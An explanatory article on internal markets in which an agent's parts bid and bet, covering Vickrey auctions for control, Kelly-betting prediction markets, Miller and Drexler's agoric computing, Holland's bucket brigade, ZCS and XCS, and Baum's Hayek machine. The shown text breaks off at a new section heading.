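# Internal markets: how an agent can decide by letting its parts trade and bet

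## What is an internal market, and where did the idea come from?

An internal market is a mechanism in which the parts of a single agent trade, bid or bet with one another, and the resulting prices or winners determine what the agent as a whole believes or does. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot or a program. Each part, or subagent, has its own rule for acting, bidding or betting, and its own stock of internal money, called its wealth, which limits how much it can bid or bet. Since the 1980s, researchers have designed such markets to allocate processor time, to teach programs sequences of actions, to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and, in 2026, to divide work among language models.

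### An auction for control

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) explains its design with a grid on which an "Up" subagent and a "Down" subagent compete for the right to move. Suppose a robot stands on such a grid, two moves from a charging point. Reaching the charger brings a reward of 10. Reward is the number that comes from outside and that the designer wants the robot to accumulate. Up can move the robot to the square beside the charger. A third subagent, Right, can take the last step from there and usually pays 8 for control of that square. Down moves the robot onto a longer route, where it often runs out of power, so control there sells for only 5.

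Subagents bid in an auction for the right to choose the next action and collect what follows from it. Suppose Up bids 6 and Down bids 4. Up wins, pays 6 to whichever subagent held control before, moves the robot, and sells control of the new square to Right for 8. Right steps onto the charger and collects 10. Gemp and colleagues define a winner's profit as the reward it collects, plus the price at which it resells control, minus the price it paid. Up's profit is 0 + 8 − 6 = 2, and Right's is 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. The earlier holder has the 6 that Up paid. These three amounts add up to the 10 that came from outside, because payments between subagents only move money among them.

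Up need not understand any of this. Its "expectation" of 8 is a number that its bidding rule computes, typically from past sales.

The state is the agent's current situation, here the square it occupies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. No subagent has a policy for the whole grid, but the auctions together produce one. The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it, so the square beside the charger has a value of 10, and Right's price of 8 is somewhat below that. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for some party. Up's utility is its profit, while the designer cares about the robot's total reward, and much of the theory concerns when subagents that each pursue profit will also raise that total. Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, aim for this result by treating a society of agents as itself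 an agent, which solves its own problem as a by-product of its members solving theirs.

The payments also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a later reward, which is hard for learning systems. Up never touched the charger, yet it earned 2 because Right paid for the square that Up delivered. Passing money backward along the chain of sales, as in John Holland's bucket brigade, is one way to assign credit.

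This sale was a first-price auction, meaning the winner paid its own bid. Up would gain nothing by bidding the full 8 it expects to receive, so it has to guess how far below 8 it can bid and still win. In a second-price, or Vickrey, auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Up can then bid 8, Down can bid 5, and Up pays 5 and gains 3. Bidding less than 8 would not lower the price Up pays and might lose it a profitable purchase. If Up bid more than 8, any extra purchase it won would be at a loss. A subagent that considers only the current sale therefore never does worse by bidding its true value.

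### A bet on rain

A second agent must estimate the probability of rain tomorrow. One subagent, Clouds, examines the sky and puts the probability at 0.9. Another, Calendar, uses only how often it rains at this time of year and puts it at 0.4. They trade shares that pay 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes the share price as its own probability.

Each trader's betting rule determines how much it stakes. Under Kelly betting, a trader's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and it stakes the amount that maximises its expected utility. It never stakes everything on an uncertain event, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If its probability for rain is p and the price is m, it stakes the fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on rain when p is above m, and (m − p)/m against rain when p is below m. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of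 Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that purchases and sales then balance when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Clouds has 40 units and Calendar has 60, the price is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. Clouds stakes three quarters of its wealth on rain, Calendar stakes a third of its wealth against it, and they trade 50 shares.

| | Belief in rain | Wealth before | Stake | Wealth after rain | Wealth after a dry day |
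|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.90 | 40 | 30 on rain | 60 | 10 |
| Calendar | 0.40 | 60 | 20 against rain | 40 | 90 |

Suppose both subagents repeat their forecasts for the following day. The price will be 0.70 if it rained on the first day and 0.45 if it was dry. The agent's opinion has changed even though neither subagent's has, because wealth moved toward whichever forecaster did better. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such bettors with equal starting wealth and beliefs fixed at random. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred.

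The robot's auction is a market for control, in which subagents buy the right to act at prices that estimate future reward. The bet on rain is a market for belief, in which they buy claims about facts. The price there estimates a probability, and the agent still needs a rule for turning that price into an action. Reward brings new money into the robot's market, whereas the two forecasters only pass the same 100 units back and forth. Tomorrow's weather settles both forecasters' bets, but once Up has moved the robot, nobody finds out what Down's move would have earned. A designer of control markets therefore has to give untried subagents some chance to win.

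### Influence as something to spend

A designer could combine the same subagents without money. With fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weather agent would keep answering 0.60 as long as the two forecasts stayed the same, no matter how often Calendar was wrong. A simple vote also ignores track records, as well as how much each decision matters to each voter. In a market, subagents earn money that gives them influence, spend it where they expect the best return, and can lose it.

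Lai (2005), in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, illustrates the spending part with two computer users. Alice has weight 2 and Bob has weight 1, because Alice has twice as many queries to process over the long run. Under fixed weights, Alice gets two thirds of the machine even when she is only tidying up memory and Bob has a client waiting. If Alice instead receives twice Bob's income and both can save, she bids little for the tidying, Bob gets most of the machine when he needs it, and Alice still does about twice as much over time.

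Lai also ran a preliminary simulation of ten users sharing one processor. When users could set their own weights at no cost, they gave every task the maximum. As the load rose, useful work fell to zero because the processor kept working on tasks that then missed their deadlines. When users had to pay out of a limited income, the system did as well as it had with perfectly honest users. The comparison assumes users with separate interests, which the parts of a single program may not have. Influence in Lai's market also comes from a regular allowance, whereas in the robot and the weather agent a subagent's budget depends on its results.

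### Agoric computing

People were auctioning computer time long before anyone proposed that programs should do the bidding. In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described a "futures market" for time on a single PDP-1 computer. Users bid tokens on paper for blocks of time, and a higher bid displaced a lower one. Users with higher-priority work got more tokens. The fullest early proposal for markets among programs was Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988). They called their approach "agoric", after the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. The parts of an agoric system are "objects", which can be anything from a small procedure to a running database, as long as they interact by sending messages.

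Miller and Drexler's argument starts from a change that programmers had already made for other reasons. In early programs any routine could alter any data, and as programs grew, routines would change data that others relied on. Object-oriented programming dealt with this through encapsulation, in which each object keeps its data private and other objects can only send it requests. Miller and Drexler compare this to ownership, writing that "computer science has reinvented the notion of property rights". A programmer can reason about an object because no other code can access its data directly, much as an owner can plan the use of a field because nobody else may plough it.

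They wanted to extend the protection from data to access and resources. An object should be able to contact another only if it created that object, was given the connection when it was itself created, or received the connection in a message from an object that already had it. A block of memory or a slice of processor time should have an owner who can sell it or keep it. The usual way of sharing a processor, in which each process takes a turn, breaks this last rule. A program that splits itself into ten processes gets ten turns and leaves a smaller share of the processor for everyone else, so programs have an incentive to split.

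The comparison with property works better for protection than for motive, because a farmer wants the harvest but a lookup table has no wants. Miller and Drexler say that simple programs have no moral claim to freedom, and that trusting them with decisions makes sense only if prices lead them to decisions that serve the general interest. Software does suit the scheme better than society in one respect, since a computer can make theft impossible, while the law can only punish it.

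The money in an agoric system comes from its users. Whoever owns the hardware charges objects for using it. The objects pass those costs on to the objects they serve, perhaps adding a royalty for their author, and the user at the end of the chain pays the total. If one person owns the machine and all the software, the money just circulates, and the charges only show what each activity costs. *Incentive Engineering*, a companion paper (Drexler and Miller 1988), gives a simple billing rule. An object that requests a service gives the provider access to an expense account, and the provider draws its running costs from that account while it works. To cap its spending, a client can open a new account with a fixed sum, at the risk that the money will run out before the work is done.

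### Renting memory and auctioning time

Programs normally free memory through garbage collection, which searches for data that nothing refers to any longer and deletes it. Drexler and Miller replace the search with rent. Landlords own storage and auction it at the price of the highest losing bid. An object pays its rent from the fees it earns for its services. If it is rarely needed, like their example of an object that holds plans for the next asteroid impact, it can charge retainers to the objects that refer to it. An object with neither fees nor retainers runs out of money, and the landlord evicts it. Rent also removes rings of useless objects that refer to one another across the machines of companies that don't trust each other, which ordinary methods can't do. Nobody has to inspect such a ring, because it has no outside income and runs out of money.

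Retainers have a weakness when several clients depend on the same object, because each has an incentive to let the others pay to keep it alive. Drexler and Miller propose treating a retainer as an investment. The object adds a surcharge to every later use and pays the proceeds to the clients that had supported it. Setting the surcharge requires honest estimates of future use, but most of the obvious ways to collect them reward lying. Drexler and Miller designed a rule to counter this, but analyzed it only for simple cases.

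Processor time raises an odder difficulty, because a program that has bid too little must run to raise its bid, but cannot run until it wins. Drexler and Miller liken this to trying "to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". Their solution is to let bids rise by themselves. They picture an auction house full of escalators, each climbing at its own speed. A process places an opening bid, often zero, on an escalator and goes to sleep. After a time t, its bid equals the opening bid plus t times the escalator's rate. At the start of each time slice, the house runs the process with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest bid. They preferred this second-price rule because it rewards working out what the time is worth, whereas a first-price auction rewards the wasted effort of guessing what others will bid.

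When demand is steady, the price of a slice settles near the total amount by which bids rise per slice, because the money bid is eventually spent. For example, if three processes raise their bids by 2 units per slice and four raise theirs by 1, and each starts again from zero after every run, the price settles near 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 units. A process whose bid rises at rate R gets roughly R/P of the processor when the price is P, so each of the three faster bidders gets about a fifth of the slices and each of the four slower ones about a tenth. If all the bids rise at the same rate, the processes simply take turns.

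When prices fluctuate, bids that rise slowly seldom reach the price at its peaks and tend to win during lulls, so the processes that place them pay less than the average price. A process with enough money will still win eventually, provided the auction house caps opening bids. Once a bid on the fastest escalator has risen past the cap, no new bid can get ahead of it, and only a finite number of bids are ahead already.

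### What the prices are for

Miller and Drexler took their account of prices from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The cost of using a resource is whatever else someone could have done with it, and no single part of a large system has information about all the alternatives. A price summarizes them in one number. If an object sells its output for more than its inputs cost, it is adding value, as measured by what the rest of the system will pay. It can calculate this from those two amounts, without other information about the rest of the system.

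They apply this to the choice between storing a result and recomputing it. An object should keep the result whenever storage costs less than the expected rate of requests times the cost of recomputing it. When memory becomes scarce, its price rises, and objects throughout the system drop their least useful stored results without central instruction.

A second example shows what prices add to a priority ranking. A high-priority theorem prover and a lower-priority fluid simulation compete for the faster of two machines. The faster machine also has special hardware that helps the simulation enormously and the prover hardly at all. A scheduler that goes by priority gives the faster machine to the prover. In a market, the simulation bids almost nothing for the slower machine, so that machine becomes cheap and the prover takes it. Miller and Drexler used this example to criticize Enterprise, a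 scheduler by Thomas Malone and colleagues that has no prices. Its machines bid for tasks by estimating when they would finish.

Users decide what they will pay for, and the market distributes memory and processor time accordingly. Miller and Drexler accept that, as a result, the objects will have diverse goals and "the system as a whole will typically have no goals". They propose to judge the system's intelligence by how well it meets goals that others set, as one judges a person taking a test. An agoric system is therefore not yet an agent like the robot on the grid, where an outside reward gives the trading a common purpose.

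They also left credit assignment largely open. They quote Marvin Minsky's 1961 complaint that if a win at chess depends on a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit would make learning impossibly slow. They reply that objects about to work together can negotiate how to divide profit and risk, and that competition will favour better negotiators. But they say little about how a system of simple parts would start to learn this way.

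### Why it was little adopted

Miller and Drexler asked why nobody had built an agoric system, and answered that small systems gain too little to justify the overhead of accounting and negotiation. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) later built *Spawn*, which they call the first implementation of a distributed computational economy. It sold idle time on networked workstations through second-price auctions. By 2005, researchers had studied such markets for 17 years, but Lai could find no commercially or freely available system that allocated resources by market.

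In *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005) attribute the early loss of interest to schemes that were too complex for the benefit they brought, and to machines that mostly had one owner and cooperative users. They add that people find it hard to say what four hours of processor time are worth to them, and that with artificial currencies, heavy users run out, others hoard, and each newcomer's starting credit causes inflation. Markets inside a program can also create monopolies. It is efficient to keep only one copy of a lookup table, but that copy has no competitor and will overcharge if it maximises profit. The programmer can fix this by merging the table with its customers, but each merger removes part of the market.

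Markets have done better among people who share machines. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental exchange at Google, from about 2009, in which around 100 bidders traded quotas of computing resources. Demand shifted from crowded clusters to emptier ones, and some bidders paid large premiums to stay where they were. The bidders were engineering teams who knew things about their own needs that the operator didn't. Someone who wrote all the parts of a program usually knows what each part needs and can assign resources directly, but when a program has to learn, nobody knows at the start which of its parts are any good.

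## How can rules that pay one another learn a sequence of actions?

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed starting with rules that nobody had selected and using payments to pick out the useful ones. He introduced this design in 1976 as the classifier system, and built the first one with Judith Reitman in 1978. Rules that help earn reward gain internal money, and the program breeds new rules from the richest ones. In the 1980s, most classifier systems used Holland's bucket brigade to pass reward back along a sequence of rules.

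### Messages, rules and bids

Schmidhuber (1989) summarises the standard system in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*. The system keeps a list of messages, which are strings of 0s and 1s, all the same length. Some messages come from sensors. On a robot, the first digit might be 1 when there is an obstacle ahead, and the second 1 when the battery is low.

Each rule, or classifier, has a condition and an action. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and "don't care" symbols, usually written #. The condition 1### matches any four-digit message that begins with 1. The action is another message, which may drive the robot's motors or may just stay on the list for other rules to match. Each rule also has a strength, which is its wealth. The system repeats one cycle:

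1. It compares every message on the list with every rule's condition.
2. Each matching rule makes a bid, which is its strength times a small constant times the number of digits its condition specifies. With a strength of 200 and a constant of 0.05, a rule with the condition 1#0# bids 200 × 0.05 × 2 = 20.
3. The highest bidders post their messages for the next cycle. They pay their bids to the rules that were active just before and set up the current situation.
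4. If an action turns out to be useful, an outside critic adds reward to the strengths of the rules active at that moment.

Occasionally, a genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with variants of strong ones. It picks two strong parents, swaps parts of their strings and sometimes changes a digit at random. For example, swapping the second halves of the conditions 1#0# and 01## gives 1### and 010#. The payments measure how useful the existing rules are, and the genetic algorithm uses this information to search for better ones.

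### How reward moves backward

Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analyses a simpler version in which one rule acts at a time and its bid is a fixed fraction b of its strength S. Each time a rule acts, its strength changes as follows:

new S = S − bS + I

Here I is the rule's income, which is the bid of the rule that acts next or, if the sequence ends there, b times the outside reward. Multiplying the reward by b puts strength and reward on the same scale. If income is constant, strength stops changing when the rule's bid, bS, equals I. If income varies, strength keeps changing, but as long as it stays within bounds, its average change over many rounds approaches zero. The average bid therefore approaches the average income.

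Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 20 and bids half its strength. In the first round, A pays 10 and receives 10 from B, B pays 10 and receives 10 from C, and C pays 10 and receives 50 from outside.

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
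| 4 | 45 | 75 | 95 |
| 5 | 60 | 85 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

The reward reaches C in the first round, B in the second and A in the third. All three strengths approach 100. No rule acts before A to receive its bid, so that bid leaves the system. In the steady state, 50 units enter the chain at C and 50 leave at A.

Grefenstette proves that in a chain of any length, each rule's bid at equilibrium matches the bid of the rule after it, so every rule has the same strength, equal to the final reward. The result requires a constant reward and rules that each belong to only one chain, conditions he considers unlikely in practice.

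### The resemblance to temporal-difference learning

The same update can be written as S + b(S′ − S), where S′ is the strength of the next rule. Each strength moves a fraction b of the way toward the next one. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton analysed in 1988, updates the estimated values of states in a similar way. When an agent moves from a state with estimated value V to one with estimated value V′ and collects reward r, the method changes V to V + α(r + γV′ − V). The learning rate α corresponds to b. The discount factor γ, which makes distant rewards count for less, is 1 in Grefenstette's model. Both methods update after each step, so they don't need a record of the whole sequence.

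Q-learning, a related method, estimates a value for each action in each state. It updates toward the value of the best next action, even if the system then tries a different one. The bucket brigade instead uses the bid of the rule that acts. If the next two candidates have strengths of 80 and 20 and the system chooses the weaker, the bucket brigade moves the previous rule's strength toward 20, while Q-learning would move it toward 80. For this reason, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the bucket brigade to Sarsa, a temporal-difference method that also learns from the action taken, as Bull and Hurst note in *ZCS Redux* (2002).

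A larger difference is that strength belongs to a rule, and one rule may apply in many states. Grefenstette saw this as an advantage, because most problems have too many states to list. But he also built a small example in which it causes trouble. One rule, here called Finish, earns 1,000 in one position and nothing in another. Some episodes reach a fork where one branch leads to the position where Finish earns nothing, and the other leads to a sure 300. Finish bids the same amount wherever it applies, so the rule that chose the worthless branch still received a large payment from Finish. After 1,000 episodes, that rule's strength was 644, against 300 for the rule that chose the better branch.

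The system earned an average of 526 out of a possible 650. A cruder scheme called profit sharing, which gives every rule that acted a share of the reward at the end of an episode, earned 628. It worked better here because the rule that led to the worthless position got a share of a reward of zero. However, profit sharing requires a record of which rules acted, and it gives a rule no credit for any reward that arrives in a later episode.

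Less has also been proved about the bucket brigade than about Q-learning. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan showed in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the correct values if it keeps a separate entry for every state and action, keeps trying them all, and reduces its learning rate suitably. Schmidhuber wrote in 1989 that nobody had proved that the bucket brigade must work as intended, and that competition between rules made it hard to analyse.

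### Why each rule needs a higher bidder after it

A rule that pays more for control than it receives afterwards loses money every time it acts. A set of rules is therefore stable only if, on average, a higher bidder or an outside reward follows each rule. A rule breaks even if the next rule bids the same amount, but many classifier systems also tax their rules, so the rule still loses money.

People who write rules by hand tend to use bids to set priorities. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to turn if there is an obstacle and otherwise go forward. The programmer would naturally give "go forward" a bid of 5 and "turn" a bid of 10, so that turning wins whenever both apply. But after the robot turns, it usually goes forward, so "turn" pays 10, receives 5 and eventually runs out of money, although the robot needs it. If bids are a fraction of strength, as in Grefenstette's model, "turn" keeps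 some of its money, but its bid falls toward 5 and it stops overriding "go forward". Holland's bids can have the same problem, because they rise with the number of digits a condition specifies and so also favour exceptions over general rules.

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, set out this condition. They credit it to the economists Martin Lettau and Harald Uhlig and, independently, to Baum (1996), whose *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* introduced the Hayek machine, an economy of small programs. Stephanie Forrest had proved in 1985 that the classifier language is universal, meaning it can express any computation. Baum and Durdanovic point out that it may not be universal if the rules must also stay solvent.

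Lettau and Uhlig used classifier systems to model how people decide what to spend. After a rule acts, its strength moves partway toward the sum of the satisfaction it produced and the discounted strength of the next rule (Howitt and Özak, *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*). *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (Lettau and Uhlig, 1995) shows that such a system may settle on a worse policy even when one of its rules is the best possible policy. *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming* (Uhlig and Lettau, 1999) traces the problem to rules that apply only in good states.

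For example, suppose a prudent rule is worth 12 when the consumer is rich and 2 when the consumer is poor. If the two situations are equally common, its strength averages 7. A spendthrift rule that applies only when the consumer is rich is worth 10, so it outbids the prudent rule then, even though the prudent rule would do better. The prudent rule is left to act only when the consumer is poor, so its strength falls toward 2 and it becomes even less likely to win when the consumer is rich. Uhlig and Lettau find that correcting the bias requires solving the original decision problem, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

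### Why long chains failed

In a 1989 review of the field, Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg described bucket-brigade chains as slow to reinforce and "quite fragile", because the early rules tended to stay weaker than the late ones however often the sequence ran (quoted in Cliff and Ross, *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, 1995). They suggested two reasons. Any step can go wrong by chance, so a sequence is less likely to reach the reward from an early rule than from a late one. Late rules also tend to belong to several sequences, so they receive reward more often.

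The update itself makes learning slow, even when the chain never goes wrong. In a chain of ten rules that each bid a tenth of their strength, the first rule needs almost 100 rounds to get halfway from its starting strength to its final one. During that time the genetic algorithm may delete it for being weak. Rick Riolo got around this delay in 1987 by designing "bridge" classifiers, which stay active from the beginning of a chain to its end and so carry reward back in one step.

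Grefenstette tested learning on a problem that took eight steps, with final rewards between 0 and 1,000. A system that moved at random averaged 250. Rules trained by the bucket brigade averaged 468, and rules trained by profit sharing averaged 632. His own hybrid, RUDI, averaged 943. It used profit sharing to choose actions and bucket-brigade strengths to sort its rules before breeding. Rules in the same chain tend to have similar bucket-brigade strengths, so offspring tended to inherit chains whole. These averages come from five runs with little tuning, but they fit the general experience. Ten years later, Hayashi and Suematsu wrote in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs* that people now found the whole approach disappointing.

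### ZCS and XCS

Wilson responded in 1994 with a simpler design, the "zeroth-level" classifier system, or ZCS. It has no internal messages, and its rules only match the current input and recommend an action. The system groups the matching rules by action and picks a group at random, with better odds for groups with more total strength. Each rule in the chosen group pays a fixed fraction of its strength into a common bucket. The system discounts the total, typically by 29%, and divides the rest equally among the rules that acted in the previous step. Matching rules that recommended other actions pay a tax.

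Cliff and Ross reproduced Wilson's results in simple grid worlds and then tried ZCS in a winding corridor of 18 squares with food at one end. ZCS could not learn this task reliably, though they had expected it to be easy because every square looked different and only one move from each led toward the food. In shorter corridors, ZCS did well with 6 squares and had brief lapses with 9. With more than 11, its worst periods were worse than moving at random. In one run with 13 squares, ZCS learned to perform almost perfectly and then had such a period for about 500 trials.

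They traced the collapses to the genetic algorithm. The simulated animal started each trial on a random square, so it always passed the square next to the food but seldom visited the far end. Discounting further reduced the reward that reached rules for distant squares. In a corridor of 14 squares, rules for the nearest square received about 85 times as much reward as rules for the farthest. The strong rules near the food multiplied, and their offspring replaced the weak ones far away. When the last rule for a distant square disappeared, the system had to create another, which had one chance in eight of picking the right direction. Rules with many "don't care" symbols added to the problem, because they could earn money near the food and then give wrong directions elsewhere.

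Bull and Hurst later got ZCS to perform optimally in this kind of corridor by changing its settings. They explain the result with a model of a one-step task. For input 0, the reward is 3,000 for action 0 and 1,000 for action 1. For input 1, it is 800 for action 0 and 1,000 for action 1. A general rule that always recommends action 0 averages 1,900, so it looks better than the correct rule for input 1, which earns 1,000. In ZCS, however, rules that recommend the same action divide the reward. As more rules share the 3,000, each one's share falls, until the general rule has no advantage. In the model, this worked when rules adjusted their strength by 20% at each step. At 80%, the general rule won, because strengths followed the latest reward too closely.

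Wilson introduced his own answer, XCS, in 1995. Each XCS rule predicts the payoff its action will bring, and the genetic algorithm breeds the rules whose predictions are most accurate. In Bull and Hurst's task, the rule that always recommends action 0 would predict about 1,900 and be wrong by 1,100 every time, so it would have few offspring. A rule that recommends action 0 only for input 1 would survive because it correctly predicts 800, and the system would use that prediction of a lower payoff to choose action 1 instead.

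XCS updates its predictions much as Q-learning does, toward the reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next state. Its rules don't pay one another and have no savings, so XCS solves the problem of careless rules largely by giving up the market. In 2025 and 2026, classifier systems remain a small specialty within evolutionary computation, and most of the work descends from XCS. Much of that work is on sorting data into categories, where feedback comes after every answer and there is no sequence of actions to reward.

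### Conserved credit and connection weights as money

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis described "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms", or PSALMs, in which total credit changes only through outside reward and consumption. In Holland's system, by contrast, money can appear from nothing, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001). PSALM agents bid to perform actions, as Holland's rules do. Some of those actions create, connect or modify other agents, or transfer credit between them, so the agents are meant to learn how to assign credit as well as how to act. Kwee and colleagues believe PSALMs were the first systems to enforce conservation of credit, but note that the third version still allowed agents to steal from one another.

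The neural bucket brigade, which Schmidhuber published in 1989, applies conservation to a network of simple units joined by connections with positive weights. Units compete in small groups, and the unit with the largest weighted input in each group becomes active. Connection weight serves as money. When an active unit helps to activate another, the connection between them passes a small fraction of its weight back to the connections that activated the first unit, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if the outgoing connection has a weight of 2 and passes back 0.5%, it loses 0.01. Two active incoming connections with weights of 3 and 1 then receive 0.0075 and 0.0025.

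Weight therefore flows from later connections to earlier ones, opposite to the signals. It enters the network as reward for correct outputs and leaks out at the input units, just as money left the three-rule chain through A. Updating a connection requires only information about that connection and its neighbours over the last few moments, whereas competing methods required information from the whole network or from a complete episode.

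He tested it on small problems. One network was trained to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on, a standard exercise that a network without intermediate units cannot solve. Over 20 runs, it took an average of 619 examples to find a solution, but five more training cycles could spoil most of these solutions. Reaching 100 correct answers in a row took about 674 presentations of each of the four input patterns. In a task with changing inputs, a network learned in 9 of 10 runs to tell whether a point of light was moving left or right.

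Schmidhuber attributed the brittleness to close contests between units. When a unit loses, the weights leading to it stay the same, but they may grow when it wins on another pattern. A slight increase can then make it win on the first pattern too, where it gives the wrong answer. In both this network and Holland's system, a single number represents what a part owns and determines how much it bids. Baum's Hayek machine separated wealth from bids, so a program could become rich without raising its bid.

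## What happened when control of action was auctioned to simple programs?

Baum designed the Hayek machine to keep the chain of payments used in Holland's classifier systems while preventing rules from profiting at the system's expense. One program at a time owns the whole world. Only the owner can act, and it collects any reward until it sells the world to the highest bidder in the next auction.

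Between 1996 and 2000, Baum, later with Igor Durdanovic, built four versions that differ mainly in the language of their programs. Hayek1 used simple rules and could solve large problems only when it was rewarded for partial progress. Hayek2 used something close to machine code, which Baum and Durdanovic found ineffective and impossible to read. Hayek3, the subject of their 2000 paper, used nested expressions made of numbers, arithmetic, tests, loops and actions. Hayek4 used rules that rewrite strings of symbols.

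### Auctions, offspring and taxes

In each Hayek3 auction, every program first carries out its actions in a simulated copy of the current world and computes a number from the result. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous owner and carries out its actions in the real world. As in the bucket brigade, the first bid on each problem leaves the economy.

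This makes the auction a kind of search, in which hundreds of programs each try out a sequence of actions and the system carries out the highest bidder's sequence. To try out actions this way, Hayek3 needs an accurate simulator of its world, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would not have.

A program whose wealth exceeds ten times a fixed sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum as starting capital. In return, the parent receives a tenth of the copy's profits plus a small constant payment. Performance hardly changed when Baum and Durdanovic set the parent's share of profits anywhere between zero and a quarter.

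Programs also pay a tax of about a millionth of a unit for every instruction they execute, which favours short programs. The system removes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital and returns what is left to the parent. If a parent invests 200 in an offspring that loses 3, the parent gets 197 back. Because a new program starts at this limit and pays tax on the computation behind its bid, it usually has to make a profit on its first problem to survive.

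The economy begins with a single hand-written program, Seed, which never bids and only creates random programs. Starting capital is zero until one of Seed's descendants earns a reward, so programs can reproduce without money. After that, they need earned money to reproduce.

### Why a newcomer should have to help

Baum and Durdanovic argue that a new program can make money only by increasing the total reward collected from the world. Suppose a newcomer buys the world for b, collects a reward r and sells the world for s, making a profit if r + s is greater than b. The next owner pays s only if it will get at least that much back from the world or from later buyers in the same position, so the reward still to come is at least s. The seller accepts b only if it could not have got more without the newcomer. If the seller's alternative was worth as much as the reward the old chain would have collected,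 the new chain must collect more.

The argument depends on six assumptions:

- Everything has an owner. In Holland's systems, several active rules usually share a reward, so a rule can profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm.
- Sales are voluntary. A Hayek owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.
- Trades conserve money, so a program can't profit from payments that nobody made.
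- Programs accept only trades that are profitable, at least on average. Random programs don't meet this condition, and a newcomer can get rich by selling a worthless position to one that overpays. Baum and Durdanovic expect such buyers to go broke, which is an argument about the long run and not a proof.
- Bids are close to what positions are worth. Suppose a program pays 6 for a position from which it and its successors go on to collect 10. A newcomer could buy that position for 7, move to one that leads to a reward of only 8, and sell it for 7.50. The newcomer would gain 0.50 while the total reward fell by 2. To prevent this, competition has to push the first program's bid up toward 10.
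- Newcomers can afford to bid. Baum and Durdanovic ensured this by setting the starting capital equal to the largest possible reward.

According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), later designs replaced Hayek's first-price auction with a second-price one, which removes one reason to bid too low. Even if all six assumptions hold, the argument covers only one newcomer at a time. If two changes help only in combination, neither is profitable alone, and the economy may stay at a local optimum, where no single change improves the result. Baum and Durdanovic's experiments support the argument, because cooperation collapsed when they deliberately broke property rights or conservation of money.

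### A Blocks World problem, bid by bid

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a standard puzzle in artificial intelligence. It uses four stacks of coloured blocks. Stack 0 is a fixed template of n blocks, and stacks 1 to 3 hold the same colours in a random arrangement. The system must copy the template onto stack 1, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it is done. It earns a reward of n for a correct copy and nothing if the copy is wrong or it runs out of moves.

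In most runs, the programs could use a hand-coded function called NumCorrect. It counts the blocks in stack 1 that match the template, starting from the bottom and stopping at the first mismatch. The bids that evolved were complicated expressions, but they came to roughly

bid = A × NumCorrect + B

where NumCorrect is the count after the program has acted, and A and B are nearly constant for each program. Baum and Durdanovic found three types of program in the evolved population. A few "cleaners" had a positive B and removed blocks from stack 1. About 1,000 "stackers" had a small or negative B, shuffled blocks between stacks 2 and 3, and added several to stack 1. "Closers" had a slightly higher B than stackers and declared the job done.

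Suppose the template has six blocks and stack 1 begins with two wrong ones. Let A be 0.9 for every program, and let B be 0.5 for the cleaner, −0.1 for the stackers and 0.1 for the closer. With these invented numbers, the auctions might go as follows:

| Auction | Winner | Correct blocks afterwards | Bid | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cleaner | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Stacker P | 2 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
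| 3 | Stacker Q | 5 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Stacker R | 6 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Closer | 6 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

At first, no stacker can increase the count, because the blocks at the bottom of stack 1 are wrong. All the bids are low, and the cleaner wins because of its B. Once stack 1 is empty, the stackers compete. They all have the same A, so the one that would add the most correct blocks bids the most. When the copy is complete, any further move would lower the count, and the closer outbids a stacker that does nothing. The profits add up to 5.5, which is the reward of 6 minus the opening bid that left the economy.

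The closer could also win too early. If no stacker could place the sixth block, the closer would bid 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 = 4.6, declare the job done and lose its money. Real runs also failed when no program could reach the next block, for example because that block lay under five or ten others.

### How bids came to estimate value

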